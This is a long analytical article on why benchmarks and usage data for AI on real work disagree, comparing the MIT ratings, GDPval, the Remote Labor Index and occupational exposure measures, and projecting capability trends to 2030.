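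People who leave the platform disappear from the data as well. Users who signed up for Claude at least six months earlier have success rates about five percentage points higher than newer users do. The difference is about four points after Anthropic accounts for the task, model, country and type of use. Longer-term users may have learned to write better requests, but people who kept getting poor answers may also have left before reaching six months.

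### What people report in surveys

Surveys can reach people who don't use a particular chatbot, or any chatbot. Handa and colleagues cite one from August 2024 in which 39% of working-age US adults had used generative AI and about a quarter used it weekly. In Danish research from late 2023, half of the workers in exposed occupations had used ChatGPT. Both are now old, but they show that many more people have tried AI than use it regularly. They also support the broad finding from the usage data that AI reached many occupations quickly without taking over most of their tasks.

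Anthropic's survey, launched in April 2026, asks people how much of their work AI could do by itself. The researchers linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Respondents' estimates were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

One reason for the difference is that survey respondents said what AI could do, while observed exposure requires actual use. The sample also leans heavily toward enthusiasts. It includes only Claude users, excludes infrequent ones, and is 12% women. People who delegate more to Claude also report that AI can do more of their work. They may have learned this from experience, or they may delegate more because they already believed it.

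Workers with at least 15 years of experience estimate the share of their tasks that AI can do at about 10 percentage points lower than workers in their first year do. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were about judgment, awareness of context and reasoning about the situation. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

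### Why use trails capability

Missing context is one reason people don't use AI for tasks it could do in a test. Real requests, unlike the MIT task instances, rarely include everything the model needs. The project manager may know from a phone call that one of the budget figures is out of date, and explaining everything like this to the model may be the hardest part of the task.

Anthropic lists other obstacles, including legal limits and the need for specific software or for a person to check the work. Authorising a drug refill could involve all three. Even if the model writes the message to the pharmacy perfectly, someone with legal authority still has to approve it, and the clinic has to connect the model to its records.

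Connecting AI to a company's systems costs about the same whether one person uses the connection or a hundred. In the earlier example, AI cut the average time for a status presentation from 4 hours to 2.1, saving 1.9 hours. If a programmer first had to spend 40 hours linking the model to the finance department's records, a company with one manager making one presentation a month would need about 21 months to recover the programmer's time. With twenty such managers, it would need just over a month.

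Thompson argues that automation will happen task by task and firm by firm, when AI is cheaper than a person after counting the cost of review and correction. This explains the usage data well. Programmers already work in text, can often test the result by running it, and can connect the tools themselves. A small clinic may get equally good answers from the same model, but the remaining work may cost more than the model saves.

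Some work continues after the connection is built, because someone has to read what the AI produces. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it makes the models and has reorganised much of its work around them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

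Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they don't have to read everything. Employees each produced more as they adopted new AI tools, and the company now writes more code per person and closes more sales per salesperson. But Wilmers and colleagues still describe human attention as the bottleneck. Cheaper models wouldn't remove it, but more reliable ones could if people trusted them enough to check their work less.

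## Why the same models score 70%, 40% or 2%

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the only models that appear in the MIT study, GDPval and the first round of the Remote Labor Index. By the MIT study's July equation, a group of ten leading models from summer 2025, including GPT-5, succeeds on about 70% of tasks of median length. GPT-5 matched or beat a professional in 38.8% of GDPval comparisons and completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects (four out of 240).

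Claude's results are similar. Claude Opus 4.1 is in the same MIT group and scored 47.6% on GDPval. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test it on freelance projects, but the slightly newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 2.1% of them.

| | MIT study | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | About 70% (group estimate) | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude | About 70% (group estimate) | 47.6% (Opus 4.1) | 2.1% (Sonnet 4.5) |
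| Pass mark | Usable without edits | As good as the professional's work | As good as the professional's work and acceptable to a client |
| Human comparator | None shown | A professional's deliverable, unlabelled | A freelancer's deliverable, labelled |
| Judge | One worker with at least six months in the job | Experts in the occupation | Majority of three trained evaluators |
| Inputs | About 150 words | A request, often with files | A brief and project files |
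| Output | Up to 700 words | Usually a file | Finished project files |
| Tools | None | Web search and code, or Claude's app | An agent with a computer |
| Median time for a person | 2.75 hours | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |

GPT-5's success rate is 31 percentage points lower in GDPval than in the MIT study, and another 37 points lower in the Remote Labor Index. The second drop is much larger when measured in odds. GPT-5's odds of success fall from about 2.3 in the MIT study to 0.63 in GDPval, roughly a fourfold drop, and then to 0.017 in the Remote Labor Index, a 37-fold drop. A factor large enough to explain the first drop may therefore explain very little of GPT-5's failure on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

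### Usable, or as good as a professional's

The MIT ratings show the effect of a stricter pass mark directly, because the answers and raters stay the same when the mark changes. But the overall rates cover all 41 models, including the old and small ones.

For a fairer comparison with GDPval, we can use only the 14 large models released in 2025, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and a task length of five hours, GDPval's median. The equations that Mertens and colleagues fitted then give these rates:

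| Pass mark | All models and tasks | Large 2025 models, five-hour tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usable without edits | 60.0% | 64% |
| At least average quality | 49.7% | 54% |
| Better than average | 27.0% | 30% |

GPT-5 scored 38.8% in GDPval and Claude scored 47.6%, both between 30% and 54%. That is about what we would expect if GDPval's professionals, who average 14 years of experience, usually do somewhat better work than an average employee. The stricter pass mark could therefore explain the whole gap between the MIT study and GDPval.

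Relaxing GDPval's pass mark supports the same conclusion. The earlier estimate was that about four fifths of GPT-5's deliverables were usable, which is higher than the MIT figure. But the experts behind that estimate judged whether someone could use the work, not whether it needed edits, so MIT's raters might have failed some of it.

The pass mark can't explain the much larger gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because in both tests the AI passes if its work is at least as good as a professional's. (Some press coverage missed that ties count. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* describes Claude's 47.6% on GDPval as the share of cases in which it did better than an expert.) The Remote Labor Index is even slightly forgiving, because evaluators had instructions not to penalise the AI for leaving out something minor if the freelancer had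 left it out too.

### A real deliverable beside the AI's

MIT's raters had to imagine how a manager would react to an AI's answer. GDPval's graders could compare the AI's work with a professional's, which probably lowers the AI's score. A grader who reads only the AI's procedure for the golf club might not notice a missing step, but she will if the professional's version includes it.

Comparison can also raise an AI's score, if the professional's work is careless. The MIT raters could compare each answer with four other AI answers, usually from a mix of strong and weak models, so an answer from GPT-5 could have looked better next to one from Llama 2. This would have raised the scores of the leading models and lowered those of the weakest, but the published results don't show by how much.

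Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index can see which deliverable is the professional's, which could lead them to reject good AI work. Two of the researchers evaluated 50 randomly chosen projects themselves and found no case in which an evaluator had wrongly rejected the AI's work. From this sample, Mazeika and colleagues can be 95% confident that the rate of wrong rejections is no higher than 5.8%.

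That limit is low for most purposes but high compared with a score of 1.7%. If evaluators had wrongly rejected 5.8% of GPT-5's failed projects, its true score would be about 7.4%, more than four times as high but still far below 38.8%. The two researchers also knew which work was the AI's, so the check would not have revealed any bias they shared with the evaluators.

### Do experienced graders give lower scores?

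The data give little support for the idea that the MIT study's low experience requirement raised its success rate, as it would have if someone six months into the job were easier to satisfy than a veteran. Older raters were slightly more generous than younger ones with the same self-reported expertise, education and income. By the study's estimate, if a younger rater accepts 60% of answers, one 20 years older would accept about 63%.

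Age is only a rough measure of experience, and GDPval's experts had passed a much stricter selection than anyone on Prolific. Still, the difference in experience may have had little effect on the scores, or even the opposite of the expected effect.

Careless raters don't seem to explain the high MIT scores either. For a task of median length, the fitted success rate is 60.7% among raters who failed one attention check and 60.2% among those who failed none.

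### How often experts agree

GDPval's human graders agree 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate this by scoring each verdict 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the professional's. Agreement between two graders is 0 when they choose opposite sides and 0.5 when only one of them calls a tie.

Ignoring ties, two graders choosing at random would agree half the time, so 71% agreement is fairly modest. This doesn't make the overall scores unreliable, because each score averages 1,980 comparisons and many individual differences cancel out. But random mistakes pull scores toward 50%. If graders chose the wrong side in 10% of comparisons, a true win-or-tie rate of 36% would appear as about 39%.

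Such mistakes affect the Remote Labor Index less, because two of the three evaluators would have to accept a bad deliverable, and the researchers then check every acceptance. This difference makes GPT-5 look better in GDPval, but only by a few points.

The Remote Labor Index's 94.4% agreement isn't comparable, because almost every project failed. When the evaluators compared two AI deliverables with each other, they reached the same verdict 56.9% of the time, with 33% expected by chance. They preferred different deliverables in only 5.9% of cases, so most disagreements were between a preference and a tie. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

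### Automated graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have both tried using AI models as graders. GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71% of the time. Coin tossing would produce 50% agreement, so the grader's margin over chance is 16 points, about a quarter smaller than the experts' 21.

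The automated grader also agrees less with humans about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. The grader can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, because it has no internet access, can run code only in Python and has trouble with sounds other than speech.

The Center for AI Safety found a much larger problem. It built an automated grader that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The center adjusted the grader's threshold until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones:

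| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated grader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, people accepted 15 projects and the automated grader accepted about 43. Even if the grader accepted all 15 that people did, about two thirds of its acceptances were wrong.

The grader still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. So it can help researchers see which of two models is better, but not how many projects either can finish. The center thinks the grader gets that number wrong because it needs the same computer skills as the agent it grades, for example to inspect the 3D model behind GPT-5.5's bathroom picture.

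Automated graders can do much better on narrower questions, such as the checklist items in APEX-Agents. Deciding whether a whole piece of work is good enough seems to be the difficult part.

The center's experiment changed only the judge and kept the projects, deliverables and pass mark the same. This raised GPT-5.5's odds of success more than threefold, an increase nearly as large as the difference between GPT-5's results in the MIT study and GDPval. All three studies used human judges, so this kind of error can't explain their different results, but it would badly distort any comparison between a study with human graders and one with automated graders.

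### Text, files and polish

The MIT study's text format may raise scores, since a model that only writes text can't submit a corrupted spreadsheet, but this would explain only part of the gap with GDPval. In GDPval, 7.3% of GPT-5's deliverables lost because of broken formatting, a missing file or the wrong file type. The true share could be a little higher, because some losses had no clear explanation. If GPT-5 had won or tied all of the comparisons in that 7.3%, its score would have been about 46%, still well below 70%.

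But GDPval's plain-text tasks have the lowest scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives win rates of 14% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 22% for GPT-5 on these tasks, well below their scores on Excel files. Text is not always easier, then, though the scores may be low because the tasks come from different occupations.

However, the MIT researchers did tell the models to write in HTML, the language of web pages, with headings and lists to make the answers easy to read. If polish influences graders, as The Decoder suspects for GDPval, it could have raised scores in the MIT study too. The 700-word limit at least prevented models from impressing the raters with very long answers.

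None of the three studies gave graders the same content with different levels of polish or at different lengths. The closest evidence is GDPval's five-point gain from better instructions. That experiment changed more than the formatting, so the effect of appearance alone could be smaller.

About two thirds of GDPval's tasks come with at least one reference file, while an MIT instance contains everything in one short text. Searching through files gives a model more chances to miss something, which should lower its score. The experiment with shortened requests supports this, since GPT-5 did worse when it had to work out where to find the data. Nobody has measured the effect by putting the contents of the files directly into the request.

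Unusable files are a bigger problem in the Remote Labor Index, but they don't fully explain its low scores. About 18% of the first agents' deliverables had corrupted or empty files or similar technical faults. Even if all of these had been good enough without the faults, the average automation rate would have been below 20%.

### More tools, lower scores

The differences in tools make the results harder to explain. The MIT models scored highest without any tools, while the freelance agents could run programs and generate images, speech and video. Tools should raise the score on any given project, and a model without them couldn't have produced most of the freelance deliverables.

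Tools don't always help, though. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through text commands and two when it could also operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The difference is too small to mean much, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-5 was failing projects because it lacked access to graphical software.

Money didn't limit the agents either. They could spend up to $30 on a project but used $2.34 on average. They usually stopped because they considered the work finished, or because they ran into a time limit or a technical problem.

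Better set-ups haven't closed the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. With the improved set-up of July 2026, GPT-5.5 completed only 6.3% of the Index's freelance projects, while OpenAI reported that the model won or tied 84.9% of the time in GDPval. Its odds of success were therefore about 84 times higher in GDPval than in the Index, compared with 37 times higher for GPT-5.

Scale Labs now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% on the freelance projects, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%, all above Claude Fable 5's 15.8%. The first two differ by one project, 51 against 50. OpenAI didn't include a win-or-tie rate in its score tables for GPT-6 Astra, so it's hard to make the same comparison for the newest models.

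### Length explains little

Task length can't account for much of the gap, although freelance projects take people longer than the tasks in the other two studies. In the MIT study, the leading models' success rate falls from about 70% on tasks that take people 2.75 hours to about 65% on tasks that take 11.5 hours.

GDPval's win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer, from a high on tasks under two hours. But even with the much steeper slope in METR's data, going from GDPval's median of 5 hours to 11.5 hours would lower GPT-5's score only from 39% to about 24%. Within the Remote Labor Index, agents do no worse on the longer projects.

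### The kind of work

The scores differ partly because the studies chose different tasks. The MIT researchers kept only tasks on which GPT-4 predicted a language model would save time, which raises the success rate. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of the projects, so including them wouldn't have provided much information.

This is sensible for a test meant to track progress, but it lowers the score. If content writing made up 10% of the projects and GPT-5 succeeded on 70% of those writing projects, its automation rate would be about 8.5% instead of 1.7%. The 10% and 70% are invented, but a small share of easier work can raise a score this low several times over.

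Most of the remaining projects involve design, video, sound or 3D models. One client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree care company, with every scene timed to a recorded voiceover. An MIT task instance based on this job might ask for a script or a description of each scene, and an experienced worker could find the answer usable. A GDPval request might ask for a storyboard, which graders would compare with a professional's. The freelance client needs the finished animation.

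A model could pass the MIT version, sometimes match the professional on the storyboard, and fail to produce an acceptable video. All three scores would be correct because they measure different things. The average of GPT-5's three results, 37%, therefore doesn't estimate its success at any kind of work.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the difference from GDPval in much the same way. They think GDPval shows that AI is close to professionals at activities many occupations share, such as writing, web searches and administrative work, and is therefore useful as an assistant. They see completing a whole project as a separate ability.

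### The part that nobody has explained

The stricter pass mark is enough to explain the gap between the MIT study and GDPval, but it may not be the only cause. GDPval's tools may have raised GPT-5's score while its reference files lowered it by a similar amount.

Much more of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index remains unexplained. With METR's slope, the longer projects would cut GPT-5's odds of success roughly in half. Wrong rejections at the highest rate consistent with the researchers' check would cut the measured odds by a factor of about 4.6. Together, these effects would explain less than a tenfold difference in odds, while the full gap is 37-fold. Both estimates are deliberately high, so the unexplained part is at least fourfold and probably much larger.

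The kind of work is the most likely explanation for the rest of the difference, but no study has isolated it. Researchers have changed the pass mark, the judge or the tools within one study, but they haven't taken tasks from one study and used them in another. GDPval includes film and video editors and mechanical engineers, whose work overlaps with some of the freelance projects. If GPT-5 did almost as badly on their tasks as on freelance video and 3D design, the kind of work would probably be the main cause. But GDPval has only five public tasks for each occupation, so the result would be very rough.

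In a better experiment, the Center for AI Safety could ask its evaluators whether a client could use each rejected deliverable without edits, even if the freelancer's version was better. It could also give the same briefs to text-only models and have experienced freelancers rate the written plans from 1 to 9. The results would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the pass mark and how much from having to produce finished files.

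## Which occupations each measure ranks high

The measures rank occupations differently. Computing jobs score near the top on exposure and account for more Claude use than any other job family, but AI's success rate on their tasks is below average in the MIT study. Repair and construction jobs score near the bottom on exposure and people seldom use AI for them, yet AI's success rates in the MIT study are highest on their tasks.

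### Nine job families on three measures

Most of the exposure scores in the table below come from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which estimates how easily developers could train AI to do each O*NET task through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and gets a score for each attempt. Like other exposure estimates, the paper's estimates rely on task descriptions alone.

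Tasks that require a human body get zero. An AI rater gives each remaining task eight scores from 1 to 10, including scores for how easily someone can check the result and whether software can simulate the work. A task with an average of 6 gets (6 − 1) / 9 × 100 = 56. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance.

| Job family | MIT success rate | MIT ratings | Exposure (0–100) | Share of Claude chats |
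|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal | 49.8% | 600 | 49 | – |
| Computer and Mathematical | 55.6% | 5,755 | 56 | 36% |
| Business and Financial Operations | 55.6% | 5,925 | 50 | – |
| Educational Instruction and Library | 61.0% | 6,050 | – | 16% |
| Office and Administrative Support | 63.9% | 5,680 | 53 | 8% |
| Food Preparation and Serving | 64.8% | 1,275 | – | 0.7% |
| Farming, Fishing, and Forestry | 68.0% | 175 | 11 | Low |
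| Construction and Extraction | 68.4% | 665 | 8 | Low |
| Installation, Maintenance, and Repair | 69.0% | 920 | 12 | Low |

The legal exposure score is an average that Mouchel and colleagues calculated from GPT-4's 2023 labels. Those labels give business and finance 52, close to the newer index's 50, so the two scales are roughly similar for office work. The usage shares are from November 2025, apart from the one for food preparation, which comes from Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*

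Of the 22 job families in the MIT study, the seven with the highest success rates all consist largely of hands-on work, including production, cleaning and healthcare support. The seven with the lowest rates are law, science, engineering, computing, business, management and the arts.

GDPval can't show which ranking is right, because Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work such as repair and construction. For each occupation GDPval covers, a model gets 45 comparisons, but on only five public tasks.

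### The text part of a manual job

The exposure average for repair includes a zero for every task that requires manual work. The MIT average excludes the tasks that GPT-4 screened out and covers only the written part of the rest. This difference is probably the main reason for the reversal.

Even when AI succeeds at a repair task, it produces only text about the repair, such as a list of things to check. A programmer's task instance usually covers more of the job, because the program itself is text.

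Many physical tasks must have passed the MIT screen. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that 43.9% of O*NET tasks require substantial physical work, and Microsoft's researchers separately put the share at 42.4%. In the MIT screen, GPT-4 removed only 37.4% of tasks. Even if every task it removed was physical, at least 5% of all O*NET tasks are physical tasks that passed, which is about 8% of the tasks that the MIT study calls LLM-addressable. The true share is probably higher, and these tasks are likely concentrated in job families such as repair and construction.

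### From 60% of answers to 38% of tasks

We can partly correct for the screen by counting the tasks that failed it as tasks AI can't do. Mertens and colleagues found that 62.6% of O*NET tasks were LLM-addressable, and workers considered 60.0% of the answers usable without edits:

0.626 × 0.600 ≈ 38% of O*NET tasks

The same calculation gives lower figures for the stricter quality levels:

| Quality of the answer | Share of rated answers | Share of all O*NET tasks |
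|---|---:|---:|
| Usable without edits | 60.0% | 38% |
| At least average quality | 49.7% | 31% |
| Better than average | 27.0% | 17% |

For the leading models of summer 2025, which succeeded on about 70% of tasks of median length, the first figure would be about 44%.

These figures don't measure the share of work that AI can do, because a task that takes up half of every day counts as much as one that comes up twice a year, and an occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions. They also depend on the assumption that AI would do as well on the addressable tasks that nobody has rated yet, more than 40% of the total, as on the rated ones.

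The largest problem is that a usable text counts as the whole task. If the text were half the work in an average task, the models would have done about 19% of the work instead of 38%. The one-half figure is assumed, since nobody has measured the real proportion, but the correction could be large.

The screen is enough to undo the reversal between computing and repair. According to Anthropic, the exposure labels of Eloundou and colleagues cover 94% of the work in computing occupations. A task on which AI could halve the time would also pass the MIT study's 10% threshold, so roughly 94% of computing tasks should be addressable. Multiplying by the success rate gives

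0.94 × 0.556 ≈ 52%

AI's success rate on addressable repair tasks is 69.0%, so about 76% of all repair tasks would have to be addressable for AI to succeed on 52% of them. That share is hard to believe, because most repair work is physical and the average for all occupations is only 62.6%. If 40% of repair tasks were addressable, AI would succeed on about 28% of all repair tasks, roughly half the figure for computing.

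### Edits, task length and strict raters

Success rates also vary among desk jobs, so the share of a job that is text doesn't fully explain them. Legal work and office and administrative work are both mostly text, but the success rate is 14 percentage points lower for legal work.

The measures rank occupations differently partly because they treat imperfect help differently. The MIT study counts an answer as a failure if it scores from 4 to 6, which means it is useful but needs edits. An exposure estimate counts a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes, even when a person has to correct the result. A programmer who gets a script with one wrong line might fix it in ten minutes and save two hours. The script would fail the MIT test, but the task would still have a high exposure score, and the programmer would probably use AI again.

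This may be why people use AI so much for computing even though its success rate on those tasks is only 55.6%. Programmers can also ask for a correction, while the MIT models had one attempt.

Task length also explains part of the gap. Computing tasks in the MIT data take a person 20.2 hours on average, and repair tasks take 5.1. If success fell with task length at the study's overall rate, making repair tasks four times longer would lower their success rate from 69.0% to about 65%, still nearly ten percentage points above computing. Legal tasks average 10.1 hours, half as long as computing tasks, but have a lower success rate.

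Across the 22 families, those with longer tasks on average tend to have lower success rates, with a rank correlation of about −0.65. This relationship is stronger than the shallow slope for individual tasks would suggest. The families with long tasks are mostly professional ones, which differ from the others in the type of work and in who rates it.

The raters' strictness may affect the scores a good deal. Lawyers rated legal answers and mechanics rated repair answers, so each occupation's score reflects both how strict its raters were and how well AI did the tasks. For example, a lawyer may reasonably reject a contract because of one risky clause, while a mechanic may reasonably accept an imperfect diagnosis because she expects to find out more when she opens the machine. The repair answer would then get the higher score.

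Researchers could test this by putting nearly identical tasks in several occupations' surveys. Making a weekly shift schedule, for example, is much the same task in a hotel, a garage and a law firm. If hotel managers accepted 70% of the schedules and law office managers only 50%, most of the difference would have to come from the raters.

### Families with few ratings

Some of the differences could also be due to chance. The same worker gave all five ratings in a set, so a cautious analysis counts each set as one rating. The farming family then has only 35 ratings, and its success rate of 68.0% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Farming could therefore rank near the top of the list or below computing.

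By the same method, the margins are about 9 points for legal work, 7 for repair and 3 for computing. The 13.4-point gap between repair and computing is too large to be due to chance. But the 5.8-point gap between legal work and computing could be due to chance, so we shouldn't conclude that AI does worst at legal work.

Exposure estimates for legal work, by contrast, are rising. Mouchel and colleagues give legal occupations 0.60 in the version of their index adjusted to Claude use, up from 0.49 on the 2023 labels. Law and business are the only two of the 22 occupation families that score higher in this version than on the 2023 labels. The opposing results for legal work could both be right if AI drafts save lawyers a lot of time but still need edits.

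### How closely the measures agree

Several studies have correlated exposure estimates with each other or with usage data:

| Measures compared | Compared across | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| ILO exposure index and the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues | Occupational groups | 0.95 |
| Reinforcement-learning index and GPT-4's exposure labels | 894 occupations | 0.91 |
| Anthropic's observed exposure and GPT-4's exposure labels | 22 job families | 0.87 |
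| Microsoft's Copilot score and human exposure ratings | Occupations | 0.73 |
| Anthropic's observed exposure and GPT-4's exposure labels | 756 occupations | 0.64 |
| Usage measures and the AI use that workers report | Occupations | 0.41 or less |

*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports the first figure and also found that the main differences are in a few occupations, such as computing professionals and assemblers. The ILO built its index from different task data, so the high correlation suggests that the method matters little for broad rankings.

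The comparison with Anthropic's observed exposure is weaker evidence because that measure counts only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues labelled as exposed. This rule excludes little actual use, but it guarantees some agreement. Microsoft's 0.73 is a better test because Microsoft's score doesn't use those labels.

The measures agree more closely on job families than on occupations because averaging hides differences within a family, such as those between programmers and other computing workers. The 0.87 figure is also quite uncertain because it covers only 22 families.

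### Agreement on single tasks

Mouchel and colleagues tested how well GPT-4's exposure labels separate individual tasks that people use Claude for from those they don't. About 7.6% of tasks had recorded work use. If we pick one of these tasks and one of the others at random, the used task has the higher label about 77% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

Among tasks with at least some exposure, the figure falls to 54%. The labels are therefore useful for ruling tasks out, but the distinction between E1 (a chatbot is enough) and E2 (more software is needed) is almost useless for predicting which tasks appear in the usage data. The newer index from Mouchel and colleagues does somewhat better, at 64% to 67% depending on the version.

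The labels differ more in how much use their tasks get. Tasks labelled E1 account for 68% of Claude use but about 14% of O*NET tasks. E2 and E3 tasks account for 29% of use and 41% of tasks, so on average an E1 task gets about seven times as much use as an E2 or E3 task. A few very popular tasks, such as fixing software errors, can produce this difference even if most E1 tasks are no more likely than the others to appear in the data.

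### Most of the agreement is about physical work

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with exposure scores before and after leaving out physical tasks. Across all tasks, the index has a correlation of 0.91 with GPT-4's scores and 0.85 with the human scores. For the 10,011 tasks that people can do mainly on a computer, the correlations fall to 0.38 and −0.10.

Both methods rate bricklaying and dishwashing as work AI can't do, but they largely differ on which office work is most exposed. Some of the fall in correlation is expected, because correlations tend to shrink when the remaining scores are closer together. The labels are also noisy. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite research by Yin, Vu and Persico in which three newer AI models applied the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues and agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels.

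The measures also rank some occupations differently. Editors, writers and physicists score high on exposure because a model can save them time, but low on the new index because a program can't easily judge an essay or a new theory. Chief executives and musicians show the same pattern. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on exposure and high on the new index. They write little, but much of their work is watching instruments and making choices that software can simulate and check. Whether the new index is right about them depends on what developers decide to train models to do.

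These results make the MIT ranking less surprising. Exposure estimates agree most on the difference between physical and non-physical work, and the MIT researchers removed that difference by excluding many physical tasks and testing only the text part of the rest. Their ranking compares written answers, so there's little reason to expect the usual order of occupations.

### Whose work appears in the usage data

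Usage rankings depend on who the customers are. Yin and Ogut report that computing accounts for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use, but only 3.4% of US jobs. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of jobs but only 0.7% of conversations. Programmers would probably use AI more than cooks on any platform, so Claude's customer base doesn't explain the whole gap.

The ranking also changes over time. Between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, 14 months apart, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking, even though the rank correlation between the two releases is 0.85.

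Usage measures match workers' own reports of AI use poorly. Yin and Ogut compared several measures based on Claude and Copilot with a national survey about AI use at work, and no rank correlation was above 0.41. Part of the problem is how chats are matched to tasks. Yin and Ogut cite research by Bick and colleagues in which more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to the task of editing written materials, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include that task. Many other people edit documents, but O*NET doesn't list editing among their tasks.

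To correct for Anthropic's customer base, Yin and Ogut recalculated the company's observed exposure measure using each occupation's share of US jobs instead of its share of Claude conversations. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers moved to the top of a ranking where statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries had been among the highest. Statistical assistants fell 340 places.

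Weighting by employment moves large occupations up the ranking even if AI affects each worker only moderately, so the new ranking isn't simply a more accurate version of the old one. It is useful for finding which occupations have the largest number of affected workers, but less useful for estimating how much of a particular cashier's job AI could do.

The choice of measure also affects which income groups look most exposed. Anthropic found that workers in the quarter with the highest observed exposure earned 47% more on average than those with none. On GPT-4's labels, average exposure rises from 0.18 for the lowest-paid fifth of workers to 0.50 for the highest-paid fifth. The reinforcement-learning index peaks lower, in the eighth of ten wage groups. Yin and Ogut's reweighted ranking places mid-skill service and office jobs higher.

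Yin and Ogut imagine a $10 billion retraining fund. If the government divided it using the ranking based on Claude's customers, 39% would go to occupations that the employment-weighted ranking doesn't identify as exposed.

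## How fast each measure says AI is improving

The MIT ratings show the slowest improvement of the main measures, with the leading models' odds of success rising by about 50% each year. The odds more than tripled each year in GDPval's first results, and they have risen even faster on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

### The MIT trend

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the leading models' success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year between spring 2024 and summer 2025, and that failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The estimates come from an equation fitted to 31,596 ratings of leading models:

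log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(task duration in minutes) + 0.411 × (years since January 2023)

For a 90-minute task, the first two terms add up to −0.164. A model released in mid-May 2024 came out 1.37 years after the start of 2023, so the last term adds 0.563. That gives log-odds of 0.399, or a success rate of about 60%. For later models, only the last term changes:

| Release date | Log-odds | Success on 90-minute tasks |
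|---|---:|---:|
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.91 | 71% |
| December 2026 | 1.45 | 81% |
| Start of 2030 | 2.71 | 94% |

The last two rows extend the trend beyond the data, because workers rated no model released after August 2025.

The yearly gain depends on task length because the logistic curve is steepest at 50%. At the start of 2025, the equation gives a success rate of 74% on five-minute tasks and 57% on tasks that take 24 hours. The yearly gains at those points are

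0.411 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 7.9 percentage points

0.411 × 0.57 × 0.43 ≈ 10 percentage points

Short tasks gain fewer percentage points, but their failures halve sooner because there are fewer of them to begin with.

The trend is fairly consistent. Separate estimates for each quarter follow the same line, and Mertens and colleagues found no clear sign that AI was improving at a different rate on long tasks than on short ones. But careless rating seems to lower the measured rate of improvement. Across all 41 models, the yearly gain in log-odds is 0.414 among raters who passed every attention check and 0.336 among those who failed one.

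Failure rates take longer to halve at stricter quality levels. They take 2.3 to 3.1 years to halve for work of at least average quality, and 3.2 to 4.5 years for better-than-average work. Mertens and colleagues describe progress at these levels as even faster, which is true when progress is measured by doubling times but not when it is measured by failure rates.

### The projection for 2030

If the trend continues, most tasks in the study will have success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. The projected range is 85% to 96% for work of at least average quality and 78% to 91% for work of better than average quality.

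The equation roughly reproduces the main range. At the start of 2030, it gives 96% for six-minute tasks and 89% for 120-hour tasks, which are close to the shortest and longest tasks in the data.

High reliability takes much longer. By the same equation, success on 90-minute tasks reaches 80% in October 2026, 95% in mid-2030 and 99% in 2034. Mertens and colleagues expect near-perfect success at average quality by about 2035, though they consider forecasts that far ahead much less certain.

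Most of this projection relies on a part of the curve that the ratings never reached. In the data, even the newest models succeed on only about 80% of five-minute tasks. A different curve could fit the same ratings and then rise more slowly, so Mertens and colleagues also tried one called the complementary log-log. It treats a task as a series of chances to make a fatal error:

success rate = exp(−C × duration^κ)

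Here C and κ are positive numbers estimated from the data, and C gets smaller as models improve. The resulting projections were similar to those from the logistic curve. A curve of this type that passes through 60% in spring 2024 and 71% in summer 2025 reaches 92% or 93% at the start of 2030, compared with 94% on the logistic curve.

This is reassuring, but the projection could still be too high just because people disagree about what is good enough. Both curves eventually approach 100%, and human ratings may not. If 30% of verdicts were no better than coin tosses, even a perfect model would fail half of those, so its measured success rate would stop at 85%.

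### Is the projection an upper bound?

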